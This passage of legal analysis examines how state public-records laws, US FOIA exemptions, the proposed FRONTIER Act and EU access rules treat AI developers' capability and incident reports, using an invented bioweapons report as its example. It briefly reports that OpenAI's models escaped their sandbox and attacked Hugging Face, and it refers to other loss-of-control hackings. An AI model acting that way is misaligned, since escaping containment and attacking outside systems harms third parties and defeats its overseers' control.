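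Agencies can still refuse many requests under the ordinary rules. New York, for example, lets them withhold internal memos, though generally not the factual or statistical data in them. That exemption would be hard to apply to a log of filing dates, but easier to apply to an official's opinion of a developer's safeguards. California agencies could invoke the catch-all exemption by arguing that staff need to discuss a dangerous finding candidly, but they would have to justify withholding that particular record.

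Some of the most urgent reports also fall outside the special exemptions. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be a local police department. California's exemption covers incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", so it doesn't obviously cover a report made to the police. New York's and Illinois's exemptions have the same limit. Police could still withhold the report under the ordinary exemption for investigations, which has exceptions.

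California's special exemption covers reports of a "critical safety incident", so it may not protect voluntary reports of incidents that do not meet that definition. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report its models' attack on Hugging Face to the state. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities anyway. If any of those messages went to a California agency, the exemption would probably not cover them. A company may therefore get less protection for voluntarily reporting a near miss than for making a required report of a death.

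Reports from members of the public are probably exempt. All three laws require the agency to create a reporting channel for both developers and the public, and none limits the incident report exemption to developers' reports. If a security researcher reports an incident through Cal OES's portal, other people probably can't obtain the state's copy through a records request. Researchers and developers can still publish their own reports, since the exemption applies only to what the state must release.

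Some filings about developers remain open to requests. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out rules that will require each large frontier developer to file a statement of its owners, offices and contacts. A privately held company will have to list everyone who owns 5% or more. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details. Section 1422 does not exempt the statements, so the office would need an ordinary exemption to refuse a request for the ownership lists. Illinois has a similar filing, which its special exemptions don't cover either.

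The AI laws also leave other disclosure duties in place. New York State Senate's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) says the act's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, and California and Illinois have equivalent clauses. If an AI incident exposes customers' personal data, a company might have to notify people under a state's data breach law even though its report to the AI regulator is exempt from public records requests. According to KQED, California requires hacked companies to reveal breaches but has no similar public disclosure requirement for AI incidents.

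### Copies in other hands

A state can exempt records only from its own records laws, so when Cal OES sends an incident report to Washington, federal law governs the federal copy. Within California, SB 53 exempts reports from the Public Records Act, but the legislature's own documents come under a separate statute, the Legislative Open Records Act. Legislators could probably withhold a copy under that statute's own exemptions.

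New York exempts any report that its office transmits to another governmental entity. This covers a copy held by another New York agency, but it can't bind an agency in Illinois or the federal government. Taken literally, the exemption would also cover the annual report that the office must send to the governor and legislative leaders, which the drafters almost certainly didn't intend. The wording may also be too narrow. The same statutory paragraph lets officials transmit "reports" or "summaries" but exempts only a transmitted "report", so a requester could argue that a forwarded internal-use summary loses this extra protection. The office would answer that the next paragraph exempts those summaries anyway.

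California and Illinois have no such sentence. Both exempt an incident report based on where the developer or someone else submitted it, not where the copy is now. An agency that received a copy from Cal OES would therefore have a decent argument that its copy is also exempt. But a copy sent from California to New York would be harder to protect, because nobody had submitted it to New York's office under New York's law.

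A state might never receive a copy of some reports. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then counts as complying with the state rule. The federal rule need not require any report to California, so the state could have nothing to release in response to a records request. New York closed this gap by requiring developers who use the federal route to send its office copies of their incident reports at the same time. In autumn 2026 federal officials were still discussing whether to make incident reporting mandatory, so states may have little to designate yet.

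### Can officials release an exempt report anyway?

An exemption from a records law normally lets an agency withhold a record, but the agency may still release it unless another law forbids that. In California, an agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public generally can't refuse it to others.

Cal OES would probably break the law if it published an internal-use summary, since it must limit access to people with a specific need to know. The same goes for Illinois, and New York's duty to limit access to authorised staff suggests the same conclusion there. No comparable limit clearly applies to incident reports, so an official who wanted to warn the public about an ongoing danger could argue that the law allows her to release one. She would also have to consider trade secret law, because a developer might sue over the release of its methods. None of the three laws explicitly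 permits or forbids officials to publish an exempt incident report.

### The portal, and what may change

In early 2026, Cal OES had not yet released its official reporting system and gave developers interim contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. It now takes reports through an online portal on its California Cybersecurity Integration Center's web pages. There, Cal OES tells developers and members of the public that they can submit both incident reports and internal-use summaries "confidentially", but the statute uses that word only for the summaries. This makes little practical difference for reports of events that meet the legal definition of an incident, because the records exemption covers them. But someone who reports an event that doesn't meet the definition may take the web page as a promise of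 secrecy that the statute does not provide.

The page does not explain who reads the filings or how staff decide which ones to pass on. *Trust but Verify* says California still has choices to make, including how to sort incident information. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES.

California has also added laws on outside checks of AI. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems' safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Governor of California's November announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes both laws in one sentence and mentions no new records exemption. This is weak evidence either way, since an announcement would not normally list one. Any confidentiality rules for what verifiers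 and auditors learn would be in the statutes.

The same announcement recommends that California expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and make developers disclose more about the use of AI to build AI. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had asked in September for ways to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings. If legislators only widen the definition of a critical safety incident, the exemption will cover more reports too. The state would learn about another incident like the Hugging Face attack within 15 days, but nobody could obtain the report through a records request. Legislators could keep the public informed by requiring a short notice alongside the confidential report, much as companies already have to disclose data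 breaches.

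## What protects a report once a US federal agency holds it?

No federal law yet exempts AI capability reports as a class, so a federal agency that wants to withhold one has to justify doing so under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Of the act's nine exemptions, Exemption 4, which covers business information, is the most likely to protect a developer's report. None of the nine covers information merely because it is dangerous. One covers records whose release could endanger someone's life, but only if they are law enforcement records. Agencies used to stretch an exemption for internal personnel rules to cover hazardous details, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 2011 in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, a case about data on explosives stored at a naval base.

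Suppose the developer in the hypothetical bioweapons case voluntarily gives all six parts of its report to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which then runs its own tests on the model. A journalist then asks the department for everything it holds on the model.

### The request arrives

The department has 20 working days to respond, though agencies often take much longer. It must search the records it created or obtained and now controls. If CAISI's testers read a file on the developer's computers without copying it, the department probably has no record to release.

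FOIA also doesn't cover White House offices whose only job is to advise the president. If CAISI sent such an office one of the informal reports the administration reportedly asked for, the journalist could request CAISI's copy but might have no right to the White House copy.

Under a 1987 executive order, an agency that may have to release a company's confidential business information must generally notify the company first and let it object. If the agency overrules the objection, it must explain why and give the company time to file a lawsuit to stop the release, known as a reverse-FOIA suit. The company must sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that FOIA itself gives companies no right to block a release.

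### Is the report business information?

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained "from a person", a term that includes companies. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, some federal appeals courts define trade secrets more narrowly for FOIA than in business disputes. They require a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. The developer's training methods (F) could easily qualify. Its test scores (B) probably would not, because the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held in 2001 that facts about how an airbag performs are not trade secrets.

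The rest of the report has to qualify as commercial information. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many FOIA cases, reads "commercial" broadly. It treated a non-profit institute's safety reports about nuclear power plants as commercial because the institute's members sold electricity for profit. But in 2023 the court held that the information must be commercial in itself, and that commercial consequences from disclosure are not enough.

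Judges have disagreed about whether material that resembles an AI safety report is commercial information. In 2018, a judge in Washington accepted that a description of how a corporation ran its compliance programme was commercial. In 2021, a judge in New York refused to treat information about Volkswagen's compliance programme as commercial, because the government had not shown that it was closely connected with matters such as sales or profits. An Illinois judge ruled in 1998 that records of medical emergencies on aircraft were not commercial merely because they came from commercial flights. Another judge held that potential damage to a company's reputation does not make information commercial.

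In the invented report, the developer has a good argument for protecting the weaknesses (E), because the safeguards are part of a product it sells. Its argument for protecting the test design (C) is also reasonable if its own staff wrote the tests. If a university scientist designed them for research, the government might have to show that the scientist had a commercial interest in the design. It is unclear whether the bare statement that the model crossed a threshold (A) would be protected. The developer would argue that it describes what the product can do, and the journalist would answer that the developer's real fear is bad publicity.

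The transcripts (D) are the most dangerous part of the report, but they may be among the hardest to withhold as commercial information, because an explanation of how to grow a pathogen has little to do with the developer's business. The developer could argue that the answers reveal how its model performs, but that would not explain why the agency needs to withhold the instructions. An official who relied on Exemption 4 alone could find it easier to withhold a plan for buying chips than instructions for growing a pathogen.

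The exemption may cover the fact that a company took part in testing. In 2015 a Washington judge let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme, because naming them could affect them commercially. The 2023 decision weakens that reasoning, but an agency might still use it to refuse a request for a list of the developers that have joined the unpublished federal testing framework.

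### Argus Leader and the meaning of "confidential"

For most of FOIA's history, an agency that wanted to withhold business information often had to show that releasing it would do damage. In the leading case, *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that information was confidential only if disclosure would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or cause "substantial harm" to the company's competitive position.

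In 1992 the same court limited that test to information that companies had to submit. Information that a company volunteered was confidential as long as the company would not customarily release it to the public. CAISI's arrangements with developers are voluntary, so reports submitted under them would have fallen under this easier rule.

The Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) rejected the test of substantial competitive harm. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps every year. The department released the shops' names and addresses but withheld the sums. After a trial, a judge found that the figures could help the shops' competitors, but not enough to cause substantial harm, and ordered the department to release them. The department chose not to appeal, but it had alerted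 the shops, and their trade association took over the case and won.

Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. He held that business information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government "under an assurance of privacy". The owner must always keep the information private, but the Court didn't decide whether the government's assurance is also necessary, because the department had long promised shops that it would keep their figures private.

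It is an open question whether information counts as confidential only if the agency assured the company that it would keep it private. Trial judges in Washington have treated the lack of an assurance as one factor among several. Others have assumed, without deciding, that the law requires one. An assurance can be implied, for example by an agency's policy or past practice. But if the agency told companies that it would publish the information, courts have generally refused to treat it as confidential.

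CAISI could therefore strengthen a developer's position by promising confidentiality in its testing agreement, or weaken it by reserving a right to publish. The federal framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't see what assurance, if any, it contains.

The developer would also have to show that it keeps the material private. The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide* tells agencies to check this first. Courts have looked for restricted access inside the company, confidentiality agreements and documents marked confidential, and they expect sworn evidence with specific facts. An official's impression of how the industry usually behaves is not enough. If the developer published its overall scores when it released the model, those scores are no longer confidential, but the breakdown by task might still be.

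### Would release do any harm?

An agency may have to release a page even if it fits Exemption 4. Under the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Supreme Court did not apply this requirement in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper made its request before 2016 and the change covered only later requests.

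Since *Argus Leader* removed the old test, judges have disagreed about what counts as harm. In 2019 a judge in Washington required the agency to explain how release would cause harm, for example by genuinely damaging the company's business and so discouraging others from giving the government similar information. She acknowledged that the 2016 law partly replaced the test the Supreme Court had just abolished. The federal appeals court in New York also requires commercial or financial harm to the company. A California judge instead reasoned that Exemption 4 protects privacy, so disclosure always causes the relevant harm.

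Under the California view, the 2016 law adds almost nothing to *Argus Leader*, even though Congress applied that law to Exemption 4, as it did to most other exemptions. The Washington and New York approach therefore seems sounder. It still doesn't require "substantial" harm, so a developer can win by showing a smaller loss than the South Dakota trial judge demanded.

Releasing the training methods (F) would cause obvious harm because competitors could copy them. For the threshold statement (A), an official might argue that developers would stop cooperating if CAISI released such findings. In 2022 a Washington judge accepted a similar worry about another industry as reasonable, but still found the agency's explanation too vague to win. CAISI would have a stronger case if it could point to developers who had withdrawn or threatened to. The reports that developers kept new models from Britain's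 AI Security Institute could help show that the fear is realistic, but they would not show that publicity was the reason.

The agency must also release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, mark where it removed anything, and name the exemption it used. If (A) is one sentence at the top of a secret document, the journalist should get that sentence unless it is itself exempt. The state exemptions, by contrast, cover whole documents.

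### The government's own test results

The journalist asked for both the developer's report and CAISI's own results. CAISI's results may be more valuable because the company did not produce them, and Exemption 4 protects them much less.

Courts have held that information the federal government generates itself is not "obtained from a person", so Exemption 4 does not cover it. In the closest precedent, *Consumers Union v. Veterans Administration* (1969), government staff had tested hearing aids using their own expertise and equipment. The court held that Exemption 4 did not apply to the test data because the government had obtained only the hearing aids from outside.

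A model that a developer lends to CAISI is in much the same position as those hearing aids. If government scientists write the questions, run the test and grade the answers, the scores are the government's own work. CAISI's promise of secrecy to the developer doesn't change that, because an agency can't create a FOIA exemption by contract.

Exemption 4's reach is less clear when the government's work contains a company's information. It can cover the parts of a federal audit that repeat or rework the company's figures. It can also cover officials' comments if outsiders could use them to work out what the company submitted. In 2021 a Washington judge applied this to the Federal Aviation Administration's comments on an aircraft maker's documents, and the appeals court affirmed the decision in 2023. In *Lion Raisins v. Department of Agriculture* (2004), a case that favors developers, a federal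 appeals court in California even treated inspectors' measurements of a company's raisins, such as weight and sugar content, as information obtained from the company.

A developer would cite the raisin case, while the journalist would cite the hearing aid case. The raisin inspectors measured a company's goods during visits to its plant, much as CAISI tests an unreleased model on the developer's servers. But CAISI's staff also decide what to ask and use their own techniques to draw out hidden capabilities, so the results depend on government expertise as well as on the product. The hearing aid case is therefore the better comparison for scores, though a court could disagree.

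In CAISI's file on the invented model, the exemption would probably cover the developer's own explanation of how it built its safeguards. It might cover a score that let competitors infer a secret training method. It would be much less likely to cover CAISI's questions, its grading method or its conclusion that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The transcripts are hard to classify because the developer's model wrote the answers, but only in response to the government's questions.

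Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from a "person", a term that includes state governments and foreign agencies but not federal agencies. A developer's secrets could therefore qualify if Cal OES or Britain's AI Security Institute passed them to a federal agency, but results that another federal agency generated in its own tests could not.

### Classified records and internal advice

CAISI could use Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information, to protect dangerous results that are not commercial. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification lists weapons of mass destruction among the subjects that officials may classify, but an official must also determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The order lets officials classify some records after someone requests them, if the agency's leadership approves.

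This would fit the transcripts and the details of CAISI's biological tests. It would fit the threshold statement less well, because the government would have to explain how a general admission about a model could damage national security. A court would probably defer to a plausible explanation, and the journalist could not read the evidence.

Exemption 5 protects certain internal government communications, including advice that officials give before a decision. A CAISI memo recommending that the White House ask the developer to delay its release would probably qualify. The exemption generally doesn't cover facts that officials can separate from the advice, so it would be a weak basis for withholding scores. It also doesn't cover the developer's own report, because the developer is an outside party with its own interests.

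Officials might try to use a lesser-known part of Exemption 5, a privilege for commercial information that the government generates. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1979 for information produced in the run-up to awarding a contract. CAISI could invoke it more easily if it tested a model that an agency was about to buy. The privilege would be difficult to extend to a public safety test, which does not lead to a contract.

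The 2016 harm requirement also applies to Exemption 5. An agency has to explain how releasing the particular records would cause harm, and can't simply assert that staff would write less frankly.

### Laws that bar release

Exemption 3 gives much firmer protection. It covers records that another law, called a withholding statute, shields from disclosure, and the 2016 harm requirement does not apply to it. To keep the exemption from expanding unnoticed, Congress requires any withholding statute passed after 28 October 2009 to cite the paragraph of FOIA that contains Exemption 3.

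Several existing laws come close to covering AI capability reports.

| Law | What it protects | Would a voluntary report to CAISI fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Information the government obtains through the section's powers, if the president deems it confidential or the company asks for confidentiality | No, because the government did not use those powers |
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure that someone voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security and asks it to protect | No, though a copy sent to Homeland Security might |
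| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Reports of cyber incidents and ransom payments to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, including voluntary ones | No, because a capability is not an incident |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 21 | Material the FTC receives under a compulsory demand in an investigation, or voluntarily in place of one | No, but answers to the FTC's demands would |
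| Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act | Business information from a partner in a formal research agreement with a federal laboratory, and some of the results for up to five years | Possibly, depending on the agreement |

The 2002 law created the category of Protected Critical Infrastructure Information. The category covers potential attacks as well as actual ones, so it suits a finding that a model can break into a power company's network, but it suits the bioweapons report poorly. The developer would also have to send the report to Homeland Security with an express statement that it expects protection. This would not protect a separate copy the developer had already given to CAISI.

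The 2022 law protects reports of incidents that have already happened. If a model hacked a hospital, the hospital's report to CISA would be exempt from FOIA. A developer that warned CISA that its model could hack a hospital would probably have to rely on the 2002 law instead, because it would be describing a possible attack.

The Stevenson-Wydler Act is the least familiar law in the table, but it may be the most useful to CAISI. It lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies, and then protect results that would have qualified as confidential business information *if* they had come from the company. That wording addresses the hearing-aid problem. But the results still have to be commercial, so the protection would not obviously cover instructions for making a weapon. It also applies only to these agreements, so a looser memorandum between CAISI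 and a developer would not be enough.

### The compulsory reports of 2023 and 2024

The federal government briefly had a reporting scheme with a much stronger claim to Exemption 3. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report on their most powerful models. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections for model weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the models do harm. California's legislators later adopted the interim computing threshold that the order set for most models.

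In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made this reporting regular, requiring companies to notify it of their plans every quarter and answer follow-up questions. Section 705 of the act lets the government demand such information. Companies that asked for confidential treatment could have relied on the section's ban on disclosure, which applies unless the president decides that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks the ban faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

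President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the proposed rule. Developers continued to give the government test access voluntarily. They could now refuse, but the information they shared lacked the protection that comes with a demand under section 705. A future president could try to revive the scheme if Congress keeps renewing the act, whose main powers expire periodically.

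### When an official could go to prison

FOIA exemptions allow an agency to withhold certain business information, and the Trade Secrets Act often requires it to. A federal employee who discloses information protected by the Act without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their job.

The Trade Secrets Act covers much more than trade secrets, including a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus" and some of its financial details. Before 2019, the D.C. Circuit held that the act covered at least everything in FOIA's Exemption 4, so an agency that could withhold a company's information under the exemption normally had to. The Supreme Court widened Exemption 4 in *Argus Leader* (2019), and the Department of Justice notes that the act may no longer cover everything the exemption does. An official who thinks the public should see an exempt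 finding therefore can't be sure whether releasing it would be a crime.

This uncertainty also affects the harm requirement. An agency doesn't have to show foreseeable harm if another law prohibits disclosure, so it could argue that the Trade Secrets Act excuses it from showing harm. A New York trial judge avoided the question in 2020 by finding that release would cause harm anyway. If courts accepted the argument broadly, the 2016 reform would do little for requests about companies.

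The Trade Secrets Act does not protect information that is dangerous but not commercial. For example, it might not apply if an official published CAISI's own transcript of a model explaining how to make a nerve agent, though she might break the rules on classified information or lose her job. Releasing information in response to a FOIA request is also lawful under the act if Exemption 4 does not cover that information.

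### The FRONTIER Act's narrow exemption

Congress has been considering a bill that would make federal reporting compulsory again. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department to receive developers' reports. Its only FOIA exemption covers assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the under secretary receives under the bill's section on independent verification. That section applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. These developers would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess them, and would have to publish redacted versions of that body's reports.

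The exemption doesn't cover incident reports and internal-use risk summaries, the filings that most resemble California's. Developers would submit them through a "confidential" channel, and the under secretary would have to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the reporting channels in an earlier draft as similar to those in state law. But all three states added an exemption from public records requests, which the bill lacks for these filings. The need-to-know rule probably wouldn't count as a withholding statute by itself because it doesn't cite Exemption 3, so the under secretary would have to justify withholding each filing under the ordinary exemptions.

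The same gap affects redactions. A developer could black out part of a published safety document to protect public safety, but would then have to send the under secretary an unredacted copy, which the bill doesn't exempt from FOIA. Exemption 4 would probably protect any trade secrets in that copy, but the government might have to classify a dangerous detail with no commercial value to keep it secret.

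Even the exemption in the bill may be flawed. It exempts the verification material from "section 552", which is all of FOIA, without citing the specific paragraph that Congress has required such exemptions to cite since 2009. A requester could argue that it therefore fails to trigger Exemption 3. The government would reply that Congress plainly meant to exempt the material and can override its own earlier drafting rule. The government probably has the better argument, but the drafters could have avoided the dispute by copying the citation in the 2022 cyber incident law.

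The bill would also override much of state law on reporting by AI developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. An internal-use summary that journalists cannot request from Cal OES could then become open to a federal FOIA request.

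Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and he hoped for a hearing in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. The bill will lapse if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it before the new one meets in January 2027. Anyone who reintroduces the bill could close most of these gaps with one sentence that extends the exemption to incident reports, risk summaries and unredacted copies, and cites Exemption 3.

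## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom treat the same reports?

If the developer in the hypothetical bioweapons case also offers its model in the European Union, it must tell officials there far more than it must tell California. EU law has no blanket exemption from public access requests for such reports. The United Kingdom doesn't require a report, but its AI Security Institute tests many of the same models by agreement with their developers, and anyone can ask the government for the results.

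### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers answer to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

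The Act leaves most reporting details to a voluntary code written by independent experts. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes three main documents that signatories send to the AI Office. A *Framework* sets out how the company assesses and limits risks. A *Model Report* gives the evidence about one model. A *serious incident report* explains harm that has already happened. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

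The Model Report would contain nearly everything in the invented report. It must explain why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable, which would be hard to do without mentioning that the model crossed a danger threshold (A). It must give all relevant test results (B) and describe the tasks, the scoring and how staff drew out the capabilities (C). It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test (D), and the AI Office can ask for more. It must describe the limitations of the safeguards and the developer's security measures (E). On training methods (F), it needs only a high-level description of the techniques the developer plans to use over the next six months, plus information about any breakthrough that changes the risks, such as a much more efficient design.

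California would accept two paragraphs about a model in internal use. But the EU's Model Report is due only when the developer places the model on the market, so the AI Office might not receive one for a model that stays in-house. The code still requires signatories to run lighter tests throughout a model's development and to report serious incidents at any stage.

Those incident reports are also more demanding than California's. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a death. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident.

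### What the developer can hold back

Signatories must give the AI Office "(unredacted) access" to their Frameworks and provide Model Reports "without redactions, unless they are required by national security laws" that apply to them. A developer therefore can't redact a training method just because it is a trade secret, and can only object to what the AI Office later does with the information.

The national security exception could matter a great deal for American companies. US law could bar a developer from passing on test results if CAISI tested its model in a classified setting, or if the test concerned nuclear weapons. It is less clear whether a developer could rely on export controls, which restrict sending some technical information abroad. The code does not define "national security laws", and it allows a redaction only if the law *requires* it, so a US official's informal request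 for secrecy would not be enough.

A second gap is that signatories must include any available reports from independent testers and security reviewers, but only as far as "existing confidentiality" obligations allow. A developer could use a strict confidentiality agreement with a tester to leave out the tester's report, though it would still have to provide all relevant test results itself. In incident reports, signatories may redact information where other EU law requires it, such as some personal data.

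The public gets much less. Signatories commit to publish "summarised versions of their Framework and Model Reports", but only if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken the safeguards. The summary of a Model Report must still describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards at a high level. A developer can skip the summary if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through assessment. The invented model would not qualify for this exemption, so the public should at least learn from its summary that it crossed the threshold. California, by contrast, requires a summary with every new frontier model.

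### Article 78

Article 78 of the AI Act governs how the Commission, national regulators, the private bodies that certify AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act handle the information they receive. They must protect trade secrets and other business information, including source code, as well as investigations, legal proceedings, classified information, and public and national security. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, presents confidentiality as a condition for "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

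Because the list goes beyond business information, Article 78 covers a transcript about growing a pathogen, which FOIA's Exemption 4 might not.

The article also requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work, to have adequate cybersecurity, and to delete the data once they no longer need it. Deletion limits what a hacker could steal, but it could also remove evidence that a researcher would later want, for example to check whether officials had overlooked a warning.

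The European Commission can hire independent experts to test a model. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider first whether an expert has adequate security, and allows it to end the appointment if the expert fails to protect business secrets. The Commission can also keep its own work secret from the developer by requiring the company to switch off logging that would record what testers do on the company's servers.

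Article 78 lets European authorities share information with each other and issue warnings. They can send confidential information to regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, so the AI Office would need one before sending a Model Report to CAISI. Unlike California, the EU doesn't expressly limit access inside the Commission to staff with a specific need to know. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended many other parts of the AI Act in July but didn't change Article 78.

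### Asking the Commission for a Model Report

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, residents and organisations a right to documents that EU institutions hold, including documents that companies sent them. The Commission has 15 working days to answer, and can extend this once. It must normally consult the company unless it is clear whether the document should be disclosed, but the company cannot veto disclosure. A requester who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

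The Commission probably couldn't refuse a request just by citing Article 78. That article requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes Regulation 1049/2001. EU judges generally try to apply such laws consistently with each other, so the Commission would still need to rely on one of the regulation's own exceptions.

Three of the exceptions fit a Model Report. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, however strong the public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". The public security exception would fit the transcripts (D) and the unfixed weaknesses (E), and the commercial one would fit the training methods (F).

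The Commission would find it harder to justify withholding the threshold statement (A). It would ordinarily have to examine the document, explain how releasing that statement would cause harm, and release whatever the exceptions didn't cover.

For certain kinds of file, however, EU judges let an institution assume that releasing any document of that kind would cause harm, without examining each one. This is called a *general presumption* of confidentiality. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted presumptions for files on state aid in 2010, company mergers in 2012 and cartels in 2014. It reasoned that the laws on those procedures let only certain parties see the files, and that public requests would circumvent those limits. A requester can rebut the presumption by showing that it doesn't apply to a particular document, or that an overriding public interest justifies releasing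 it. Otherwise, the institution can withhold the whole document, including the harmless parts.

No EU court appears to have decided whether a presumption against disclosure covers AI safety reports. The Commission would have a strong case for one once it had opened formal proceedings against a developer, because the 2026 implementing regulation restricts access to the files in those proceedings much as competition law does.

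A routine Model Report is different, because developers send it whether or not anyone suspects them of breaking the law. The closest comparison may be the clinical study reports that drug companies send to the European Medicines Agency. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), a company tried to stop the agency from releasing one. The Court of Justice held that the agency didn't have to presume that the report was confidential, and that the company had to explain specifically how disclosure would harm it. A developer would find it difficult to show specific harm from the release of a general statement about its model. But the medicines agency wanted to release the report, and the Commission might not want to release Model Reports. The ruling doesn't settle whether the Commission may presume that they are confidential.

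An overriding public interest is also hard to prove, because the requester must give specific reasons and can't rely on the general value of transparency. The German politician Patrick Breyer requested documents about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested an AI lie detector for travellers, arguing that the public needed to debate such technology early. The General Court ruled only partly in his favour in 2021, partly because the project was still research, and the Court of Justice rejected his appeal in 2023. Someone who asked about a model that millions of people already use would have a better argument.

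There is no public sign that anyone has obtained or been refused a Model Report under Regulation 1049/2001. The AI Office's enforcement powers are a few months old, so the first dispute may not come for some time.

### The Commission's first demands

In late August 2026 the Commission used its new powers to ask developers about their security practices. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed this in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the companies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring of models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame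 des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), a Commission spokesman said the Commission was also in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents, but gave no details. Euractiv had reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, a notification that California's law did not require.

Lawyers' accounts of the requests leave some doubt about whether companies had to answer. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first ones to 24 August and notes that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Under the July amendments, companies do not have to reply to a "simple request" about an AI *system*. But the AI Office sent these requests to developers of general-purpose *models*, which come under a separate rule.

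The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) does not distinguish between simple and binding requests about models, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply with a request. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, which seems the better reading even though Article 91's title uses only the word "request".

Article 78 protects the companies' replies. The implementing regulation adds further rules, but its main ban on disclosing business secrets covers only information the Commission obtains for proceedings it has formally opened. The August requests were a preliminary step. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and Arab48 noted that the requests did not mean any company had broken the law.

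If the Commission opens proceedings and sends a developer its preliminary findings, the developer gains a right to see the evidence. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally read the whole file without redactions, including documents from competitors, but may use what they read only for that case or related ones. The developer's employees don't get this unredacted access. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside lawyers and experts, if disclosure would harm the document's owner more than it would help the defence.

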